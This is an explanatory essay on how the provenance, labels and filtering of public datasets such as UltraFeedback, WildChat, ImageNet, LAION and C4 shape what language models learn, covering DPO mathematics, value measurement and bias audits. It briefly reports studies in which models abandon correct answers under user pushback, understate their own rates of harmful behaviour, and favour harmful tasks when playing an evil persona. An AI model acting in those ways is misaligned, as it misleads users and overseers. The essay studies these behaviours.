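# How the provenance and documentation of public datasets shape what models learn to value

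## How do public datasets shape a model, and what does it mean for a model to value something?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until its predictions fit a large body of examples, rather than by writing rules for its behaviour. The examples therefore determine much of what the model knows, how it phrases things and which way it leans when people disagree. Many of them come from public datasets, which anyone can download and which include copies of web pages, logs of conversations with chatbots, and judgements about which of two answers is better. A dataset's provenance is the history of who or what produced it, how its makers collected it and under what terms, and what they or others have done to it since.

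### One assistant, stage by stage

Suppose a small company builds an assistant entirely from public data, and a user later asks it whether cities should ban cars from their centres. The company could copy a complete, published training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with the data for every stage of training. The models are small, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but their training stages follow the usual order. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same sequence for modern language models in general.

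Pretraining comes first and takes over 90% of the computing effort. The model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, in this case Dolma 3 Mix, which holds 5.93 trillion tokens. About 76% of them come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and most of the rest from academic PDFs and computer code. This is too much text for people to read, so programs select it. Filters for spam, adult content, unusual length, repetition and language cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page for quality, and the highest-scoring pages could appear in the mix up to seven times. The team trained this classifier on examples of good text that included WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The model can therefore learn to favor text that resembles chatbot conversation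 before anyone has compared two answers.

The result is a base model. When asked about cars in cities, it may produce an argument, another question or something like a newspaper comment thread, because all of these follow such a question somewhere on the web.

Midtraining continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller, selected corpus. Olmo 3 used Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, of about 100 billion tokens, in which web pages and PDFs make up roughly a third. Much of the remainder is synthetic data, text that another model wrote. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9 billion tokens. (A further stretch of training on long documents follows, to help the model handle long inputs.)

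In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Dolci Instruct SFT, the Olmo team's dataset for its general-purpose assistant, draws on about 2.15 million prompts, 302,406 of them from WildChat. The team replaced answers by the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by GPT-4.1. The imagined assistant now replies to the question about cars in the style of those examples. If they tend to lay out both sides, training pushes it to do the same.

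The last stage that matters here is preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give preferred answers. Dolci Instruct DPO, the dataset for this stage, has 259,922 prompts, of which 22,303 come from an earlier public dataset called UltraFeedback. For many pairs, the team treated an answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, without a person choosing between them. For others, GPT-4.1 was the judge. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that most popular datasets for this kind of training are now synthetic, although older ones that record human choices, such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, remain in use. Olmo 3 is then trained with reinforcement learning, largely on tasks where a program can check the answer.

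### How comparisons become a training signal

A preference dataset is a list of records, each with a prompt, two or more answers and a label for the preferred one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between measurable and expressed preferences in such a dataset. A measurable preference is a feature on which the paired answers differ. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which answer the annotators chose. If both answers to the question about cars are neutral in every pair, the labels can't show what annotators think of a ban, however many there are, and will reflect whatever else differs, such as tone or length.

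To turn labels into something a model can learn from, developers usually assume that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores sets the odds of a choice. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose answer A sets out the arguments for and against a ban, and answer B urges the ban. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8, the gap is 1.2 and the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.301), or about 77%. In training, the scorer's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice. The penalty is 0.26 if the annotator picks A. If the annotator picks B, it is 1.46, and training moves the two scores closer together. Many thousands of these corrections produce a reward model, which scores how good an answer is.

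The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A figure of 77% can describe a population in which everyone wavers between A and B, or one in which 77% firmly favour A and the rest firmly favour B. Sencar and colleagues warn that merging the judgements of a mixed population into one signal can hide such differences in values.

The scores still have to change the assistant. The standard method looks for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known exact solution:

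p(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here p_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving answer y to the prompt, p(y) is the new probability, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. To prove the formula, we divide the quantity to maximise, the average of r(y) − β log(p(y) / p_ref(y)), by −β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm then leaves the divergence between p and the distribution in the formula, plus a term that does not depend on p. A divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best p is the one in the formula.

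Suppose the reference model gives the balanced answer A 20% of the time and the campaigning answer B 80% of the time, ignoring all other answers, and annotators prefer A to B by 77 to 23. The new model gives A about 45% of the time with β = 1, 73% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1. A weak penalty (a small β) can turn a moderate majority among annotators into nearly uniform behaviour, while a strong one leaves the behaviour learned in earlier stages largely in place. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the new model does too, however well that answer scores.

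Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced and Olmo 3 uses, solves this formula for the reward r, expressing it through the ratio of new to reference probability. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the unknown Z, because Z is the same for both answers to a prompt. Developers can then train the assistant directly on the pairs without building a separate reward model.

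### What "values" means, and three ways to measure it

A model's learned values are its consistent tendencies to favour some answers, actions or outcomes over others, as measured in its behaviour or in scores. This is a narrower meaning than the usual one, in which a person's values are roughly what that person cares about, but researchers can test for such tendencies. They affect users whether or not the model cares about anything.

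A model's values may also depend on the role it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted a utility function to a model's choices between tasks and trained a probe to read those utilities from the model's internal activity. The probe scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but the order flipped when the model played an evil character. Strictly speaking, a measured value is a property of a model in a particular role, which in most studies is the default assistant.

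One way to measure values is to ask open-ended questions and classify the stance of each answer as support, neutral or oppose. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses 550 contested questions, fifty on each of eleven topics such as immigration and abortion. It draws five answers to each question, has GPT-4o estimate the probability of each stance, and averages the results by topic. If a model gave three clearly neutral answers and two clearly supportive ones to a question, that question would score 0.4 for support, 0.6 for neutral and 0 for oppose. The method tests answers similar to those a user would see. Its results also depend on the choice and wording of the questions and on GPT-4o's classification of the answers, though a manual check of 100 cases found 92% agreement. The neutral label can cover both a careful survey of the arguments and a refusal to engage.

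Another way is to describe two actions and have the model choose. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) borrows two terms from economics. Stated preferences are the principles a model gives when asked in general, and revealed preferences are the pattern in its decisions about concrete cases. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 24 models. It ranked sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy, once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in 3,000 written dilemmas, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the correlation was about 0.2 when every question forced a choice. Forcing a choice produces a ranking even for a model with no settled order of values. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal" to the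 abstract questions, which removed its weakest opinions from the ranking. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation fell to zero or below for many models because so few firm choices remained.

A choice in a written dilemma also has no consequences for the model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead made models carry out the tasks they picked. Models chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. All 20 models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks.

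Reward-model scores are the third measure. They are exact, take little compute, and can be produced for answers that the assistant would seldom give. But scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, so a 2.0 on car bans and a 1.0 on abortion do not show that the model favours the first answer more. Scores also don't explain why one answer beat another. The reward models that Movva and colleagues trained on widely used datasets predicted choices with an average accuracy measure of 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but did not give reasons for those choices. Finally, the scores describe the reward model, and the assistant trained against it may behave differently because it has its own starting tendencies and its own β.

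### Do a model's answers predict its conduct?

Much of this concerns what models say, which may not predict what they do. There is good evidence for that doubt when models are talking about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and compared the predictions with measured rates in nine evaluations. The average correlation was +0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to +0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at +0.28. Models also reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

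Stance measurements partly avoid this problem because they record what the model does when a user asks for a view, and answering questions is most of an assistant's work. They are weaker evidence of how the model will act in other ways. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models rank 72 entities by preference, then tested the models in separate conversations. Preferences correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with advice on where to donate, and models refused more often to give such advice when it involved entities they liked less. On a reading test where correct answers would earn a donation for a named entity, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no relation. On complex tasks requiring many steps and tools, the researchers found no effect.

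Later work has not settled the matter. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that the recipient of a donation affects how long models persist in the multi-step task leading to it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models expressed more concern for others and for the environment in questions on those topics than they showed in their choices in strategic games. On this evidence, stated preferences predict a model's advice fairly well but its effort and strategy poorly, so a report of a model's values needs to include how they were measured.

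### Data, records and behaviour

The contents of a dataset, its documentation and the behaviour of a model trained on it are separate things, as the length of answers shows. In many preference datasets the preferred answers are much longer than the rejected ones, which anyone with the files can confirm by counting the words. Ettinger and colleagues write that they limited the gap to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of their preference data, and a reader can check that statement against the files. To find out whether the finished assistant rambles, someone has to run it.

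None of the three guarantees the others. An audit of a dataset's contents can find a skew that no datasheet (a structured document about a dataset's origins and uses) mentions. An accurate record can still omit something that turns out to matter. A model may ignore a pattern in its data, or pick up one that nobody intended. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature even if that feature didn't cause the annotators' choices. Even a full release needs to be interpreted with some care. For example, the training mixes published with Olmo 3 are reconstructions of what the team sampled during the actual runs.

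Leading developers also train on private data, and studying public datasets can't reveal what it contains. Public data still matters, partly because so many people reuse it. Olmo 3 uses WildChat in its quality classifier, its fine-tuning data and its preference data, and Bhatia and colleagues chose WildChat for their own experiments because it is so widely used. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 recipe and reuses its fine-tuning and preference data. A flaw in one popular dataset can therefore reach models whose developers never looked for it. Public datasets also now contain many answers written by GPT-4.1 and other closed models, which can pass on those models' habits.

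The other reason is that outsiders can inspect public data. Sencar and colleagues point out that many developers build on released models whose pretraining data is unavailable. A researcher who finds an odd preference in such a model cannot trace it to a source. With open data, the researcher can search the corpus, change one part of the data, retrain the model and compare the results. Such experiments show how a property of data becomes a tendency in a model, but they do not establish how strong the same effect would be in a much larger commercial system.

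## How many labels in widely used datasets are wrong, and what do models learn from the errors?

Labels are among the easiest parts of a public dataset to check, because a second person can look at the same example and judge whether its label fits. A label error is one that is wrong by the dataset's own definition, such as "cheetah" on a photograph of a tiger. The most thorough checks have covered image datasets, where the right answer is usually clear. Preference datasets are harder to check because they record opinions, but the image audits show how researchers count label errors and how those errors affect models.

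### The 2021 audit

Developers measure a model's accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they keep out of training. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten standard datasets: six of images, three of text and one of sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they first narrowed the search with confident learning, a method from *Confident Learning* (2019) that compares labels with a model's predictions.

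Suppose a picture is labeled "tiger", but a model that did not train on it gives a probability of 5% to tiger and 90% to cheetah. Confident learning sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on pictures with its label. If the threshold for cheetah is 80%, this picture is above it and counts as a probable cheetah with the wrong label. The method counts every picture this way in a table of given labels against probable true labels, which it uses to estimate the overall error rate. It then ranks the pictures by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label, here 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85. It flags the lowest-ranked pictures as suspected label errors, using the estimated error rate to decide how many to flag.

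Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then reviewed each flagged example. For the two largest datasets, they reviewed only a sample. Each worker chose the given label, the model's alternative, both, or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label alone or with the alternative. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged examples as errors.

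The estimated error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of 50 million doodles. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%.

These figures exclude errors that the method did not flag. When experts examined a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, spending about a minute on each instead of five seconds, they judged 16% of the labels to be wrong. This raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. But more than half of those extra errors involved pictures that fitted both the original label and the alternative. Without such pictures, the experts' judgements imply an error rate of roughly 9%.

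Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but it reordered the models on the images whose labels people had corrected. On these images, the large model NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. ResNet-18 would also overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole corrected test set if such images made up about 9% of it instead of 2.9%.

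Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce annotators' systematic mistakes because they are better at learning them. Their comparison may exaggerate this effect. An image entered the corrected subset only if people accepted an alternative label that a ResNet-50 had proposed, which favors models that resemble ResNet-50.

### What newer audits have found

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 of these images from scratch. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects a person would notice immediately and named the class of each. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any ImageNet class. A third of the images had more than one valid label.

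*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares this work with a 2020 relabelling in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. Excluding images the annotators were unsure about, Guo estimates that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the new relabelling and 15.7% according to the older one. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so the estimated error rate depends on who checks the labels and by what rules. Volkov and colleagues report that most researchers still use the original labels from 2012.

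The new labels raised some models' scores much more than others'. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gained 5.1 percentage points of accuracy, while EVA-02, an image classifier, gained 0.05. EVA-02 still led by 91.4% to 77.6%. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels gained least, possibly because they had already learned some of the dataset's labelling patterns. On ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images, Guo found that corrected labels moved the top ten models by at most two places. These results fit the 2021 finding that corrections change scores more than overall rankings.

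Label errors are much more common among the examples that models get wrong. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Benchmark builders often collect "hard" examples by keeping whatever current models get wrong, which can fill the benchmark with label errors.

Confident learning can also miss wrong labels, because its predictions come from a model trained on the same kind of labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a public collection of scanned documents, which took seven annotators about two years, and found a wrong or uncertain label on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2% to 6% and caught between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels. When many labels are wrong in the same way, the model learns the error and predicts it with confidence, so the method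 doesn't flag those labels.

### When is a preference label wrong?

Annotators of a preference dataset make errors when they misread an answer, click the wrong button or ignore an instruction to prefer the accurate answer. But if two annotators pick different answers about banning cars from city centres because they disagree about the ban, both labels correctly record what the dataset set out to collect, and "correcting" one would replace one person's view with another's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, similarly lists preference ambiguity, where different answers suit different users, separately from label noise.

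Software can't easily distinguish errors from disagreement. If 77% of annotators prefer a balanced answer, an accurate model will give the other 23% of labels a low probability, whether those annotators were careless or sincerely disagreed. People can also struggle to make this distinction, even with less political material. In the 2021 audit, 552 of the 725 errors that workers confirmed in a set of film reviews were cases where no option won a majority. Some of these reviews may have been mixed.

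Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, applied confident learning to five public preference datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These are flags, and in the 2021 audit about half of the flags were false alarms. The highest figures are also implausible as rates of random error. If 48% of SHP's labels were random mistakes, no model could correctly predict many more than 52% of them. Yet Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, report a reward model that predicts 73.7%. A likely reason for the high figures is that Pan and colleagues treat each answer on its own, while labels in SHP and HH-RLHF compare two answers. A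 middling answer can win one comparison and lose the next without anyone making a mistake. (HH-RLHF, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, also has quality problems of its own.)

The 6.1% figure for UltraFeedback may understate how many labels people would dispute. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites human agreement of only 59% to 68% for this dataset and finds that a separately trained reward model reproduced about 75% of its orderings. Neither figure shows how many labels are wrong, because that depends on the standard used to judge them.

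*Helpful or Safe?* shows that how many labels seem wrong depends heavily on the standard used to judge them. It re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three automatic scorers. Two general-purpose scorers agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but one that rated safety agreed on only 45.2%, slightly below chance. A developer who changed the labels to match the safety scorer would reverse more than half of them, which would change the dataset's priorities as well as fix mistakes.

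### The scoring fault in UltraFeedback

Some scores in the UltraFeedback dataset were clearly wrong. Cui and colleagues collected four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 saw the four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. It also critiqued each answer separately and gave it an overall score. Developers then used the overall scores to make a simpler version with one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt, and trained the model Zephyr-7B-beta on it.

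Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted the chosen answers by score and noticed that some had the top score of 10 but a very negative critique. It found hundreds of such cases and later traced the problem to about 2,000 examples, or roughly 3% of the dataset. An outsider could find this fault only because the release included the critiques as well as the scores.

While work on a repair continued, Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four separate ratings. This changed the chosen answer in about half of cases. The faulty scores can explain only a small part of that. Most of the change must have come from the switch in scoring method, even though GPT-4 had produced both sets of scores. Cui and colleagues had already found that a reward model trained with the overall scores was less accurate on one human-labelled dataset than a model trained with the averaged ratings (62.0%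 against 65.2%). They suggested that GPT-4 applied less consistent standards when it rated answers one at a time.

People who use the simplified data still have to clean it. *MAPES* (2026), which trains models on several values at once, started with 43,080 pairs in which the overall preference favoured the chosen answer. It discarded 5,417 of these, about one in eight, because the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one on any of the four ratings.

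### Random and systematic error

The effect of wrong labels on a model depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose that 90% of people truly prefer answer A to answer B, and that 20% of labels flip at random. The dataset then records A as preferred in

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

or 74% of cases. The log-odds, which equal the score gap in the Bradley-Terry model, fall from ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20 to ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05, so the preference is about half as strong but keeps its direction. This holds for any preference as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

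Preference optimization can hide even this loss. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and β = 0.5, then by the previous section's formula for the best model, the new model gives A about 99% of the time after training on the clean labels and 89% after training on the noisy ones. With β = 0.1, it gives A more than 99.99% of the time in both cases.

Developers can also correct for random error if they know its rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels. In this example, the same correction gives a true share of (0.74 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.90. At a flip rate of 50%, the divisor is zero and the labels contain no information about the true share.

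Errors that favour one kind of answer are more dangerous. *CleanRM* (2026), a paper on training reward models from noisy feedback, uses separate error rates for the two directions. To apply this idea to pairs, let A be a short answer and B a long one, and suppose that people are evenly split between them. If 20% of the labels that should favour A go to B by mistake, and none go the other way, the dataset records A as preferred only 40% of the time. The log-odds of A are then −0.41, a preference for long answers that the population as a whole does not have. With β = 0.1 and the same reference model, the trained model gives the long answer about 98% of the time. The same errors would turn a 60% majority for A into a recorded share of 48%, reversing the preference. Collecting more labels of the same kind would make the recorded share more precise but would not correct it.

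Human judgement can also produce systematic errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared annotators' overall scores with the specific faults they found in each answer. Refusing to answer lowered the scores most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less. If a dataset's instructions put accuracy first, such labels will repeatedly err in favour of answers that respond to the request but get the facts wrong. The faulty UltraFeedback scores also erred in one direction, giving top marks to answers that GPT-4's own critiques had condemned.

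A model can learn a new preference from a systematic labeling error only if the error correlates with some feature of the answers, such as length or confidence. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. Random noise gradually lowered their accuracy on a standard benchmark, to near chance when all labels were random. Under what the paper calls systematic shift noise, accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. The shift may have had little effect because it was unrelated to what the answers said.

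### Do label errors change values?

Fairly good evidence suggests that label errors make models perform worse. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that conflicted with a reward model's output, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Models trained on the flipped labels beat their starting model more often than models trained on the original labels did. *When Data is the Algorithm* removed pairs whose labels conflicted with a reward model's output, and scores rose on almost all benchmarks. But both papers used a reward model to identify wrong labels, so some of the gain may have come from making the labels more uniform. Neither result shows whether the models came to favour different answers on contested questions.

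Argilla trained a model called Notus on its rebuilt version of UltraFeedback. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, Notus differs from Zephyr only in its preference data. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Notus won 91.4% of the time and Zephyr 90.6%. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. Changing about half of the chosen answers made little difference to these general measures of quality. The two models could still differ in their values, since neither test measures them.

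The evidence most relevant to values is about safety. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, reward models kept an accuracy of 0.743 or more on safety comparisons under every kind of noise except fully random labels. This suggests that random errors leave a preference for safe answers mostly intact, at least in the reward model. Pan and colleagues trained reward models on labels with simulated errors, used those models to train assistants, and tested whether the assistants complied with harmful requests, which is partly a matter of values. But simulated errors can't show how the errors already in public datasets affect models.

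Many other experiments have the same limitation. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to correct labels during training, randomly swaps the chosen and rejected answers in up to 30% of pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses random swaps to represent human labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random swaps can weaken a preference, but they don't favour any kind of answer, so they are a poor test of whether label errors can create new values. They also represent genuine disagreement as random.

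None of these studies measured the stances of models trained on faulty and corrected labels. A first comparison would be easy, because Zephyr and Notus are both public and anyone could ask them the 550 contested questions that Bhatia and colleagues used. But any difference in their answers would reflect both the scoring fault and the new scoring method. To isolate the fault, researchers would have to train the same model twice, changing only the 2,000 or so faulty examples.

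## Whose words and pictures are in the data, and what do the filters remove?

Most training data, such as the text in a pretraining corpus, has no labels to check for errors, so an auditor has to ask whose text it is and what is missing. Dataset makers can skew the content when they collect it, by taking far more from some people than from others or by including material that demeans some people. They can also skew it when they filter it, by removing some people's words more often than others'.

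### What the makers collected

The ImageNet pictures in the previous section came from a subset with 1,000 categories. The full dataset has about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. Its makers took the category names from WordNet, a twentieth-century database of English words that includes slurs. They dropped every category that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but many offensive ones remained.

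In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues reviewed ImageNet's 2,832 categories for people. Twelve graduate students flagged a category as unsafe if its name was offensive in itself, or if it could offend when misapplied, as with religions and sexual orientations. They flagged 1,593 categories, which held 600,040 images. Of the other 1,239, the team found only 158 that describe something a photograph can show. A picture can't show that someone is a philanthropist, for example, so that label mostly reflects an annotator's assumptions. The team planned to delete the unsafe categories and advised developers to train only on the 158. But the 1,000-category subset that most researchers use has just three categories for people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so models that used only this subset weren't trained on the offensive labels.

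Nobody chose categories for the LAION datasets, which pair images from Common Crawl with their alt-text, the short description that a web page stores for each picture. LAION-400M has about 400 million pairs. Its makers used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, to discard poor matches. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found that the remaining pairs included pornography, depictions of rape, and racist slurs. (Web datasets can also contain personal information and illegal images.)

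That first audit showed that the dataset contained such material. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) estimated how much there was and checked whether the share grew in LAION-2B-en, a later LAION release of more than two billion English pairs. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. A program called pysentimiento gave each caption separate probabilities of being hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and they counted a caption if any of the three exceeded 0.5. The rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger.

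The headline figure, a rise of 12%, is cautious because it compares the top of the first estimate's margin of error with the bottom of the second's. The central estimates differ by 15%. The rate rose from about 30 captions in 10,000 to about 34, or some eight million captions in the larger dataset. The dataset's size may not have caused the rise, because LAION also loosened its CLIP filter, lowering the required match score from 0.30 to 0.28. The rate also depends on what pysentimiento classifies as hateful. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to a caption claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers might call partisan instead.

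LAION supplies a safety score for each image so that users can remove explicit ones, but the score does not reflect the caption. Among sampled image-caption pairs rated safe at the recommended cut-off, 0.24% still had captions that were probably hateful. Birhane and colleagues found harmless pictures with captions about sexual violence against women.

A dataset can also be skewed without any single item being offensive. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million people in the dataset's pictures. The software labeled about 42% as men and 35% as women. The team then looked at captions containing any of 63 words related to crime. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared with these captions about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict, people who looked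 Black about one and a half times as often, and people who looked white 22% less often. Some of these captions may accurately describe news photographs, but a model can still learn the association from them. The racial labels are rough, since even two human annotators agreed on them only moderately.

### How a list of banned words shaped C4

Text corpora come from the same web, but filters shape them more. Google built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of 365 million English documents, to train its T5 models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the first documentation of C4.

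C4 comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot, taken in April 2019. Its largest source is Google Patents. More than a tenth of the patents came from patent offices that require a language other than English, so many of those are probably machine translations. Wikipedia and large news sites are also among the largest sources. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51% were on servers in the United States. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. Server location is only a rough guide to where writers live, because a Nigerian writer's site may run on an American server.

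Google's team then deleted lines that did not end in a punctuation mark or had fewer than three words, and documents with fewer than five sentences. They kept only documents that a language detector classified as English with at least 99% probability. Finally, they removed every document that contained even one word from a public list of "bad" words, whatever the document was about. The list, originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, includes slurs and pornographic terms, but also the word "sex".

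Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with and without this last step to see exactly what it removed. The list removed about 30 million documents, which made up 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, so this rule would tend to remove long documents even if their language were no cruder than that of short ones.

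The auditors sorted 100,000 of these documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law or politics. Among mentions of identity, those of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the auditors judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage and dating. By this count, most of the sample was material the list was meant to catch, but the loss was still large for a group whose ordinary life is often described with one of the listed words.

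The auditors then estimated the dialect of each document with a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

The list is probably not the main reason why C4 contains so little African American English. The audit found that documents in the dialect make up 0.07% of the final corpus, and restoring the 42% that the list removed would raise their share only to about 0.11%, so they were already rare before the list was applied. Common Crawl may hold few of them, the earlier filters may have removed some, and a dialect model trained on tweets may fail to recognise the dialect in longer and more formal writing.

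### What counts as good writing

Unlike a banned-word list, which removes what its users consider bad, a quality filter selects what they consider good, usually by scoring each page on how closely it resembles a set of reference texts. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell books, Wikipedia articles and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl. According to a comparison of filters in *AboutMe* (2024), OpenAI then sampled pages by score, so a low score made a page less likely to be included but did not rule it out.

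Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers, chosen because each school could be linked to census data. The classifier gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was modest. Scores were about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher.

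The effects add up, though. One school might be in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees, and another in a wholly rural county where 20% do. If the urban school also had eight times as many students and local homes worth four times as much, the team's estimates would put its average score about 13 points higher. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and topic mattered more than any of them. Opinion pieces entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points above those about food.

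Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether the classifier picks out better writing in some other sense, which would make all this matter much less. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction. For essays from an English language exam, the question the student answered predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiners' marks did.

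Different filters can therefore skew a corpus in different directions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven of them on sentences or documents from Common Crawl that name a real person. They sorted the people by gender and by whether they came from a Western or a post-colonial background. Four of the filters removed these shares of the mentions:

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
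|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's banned-word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on popular web pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

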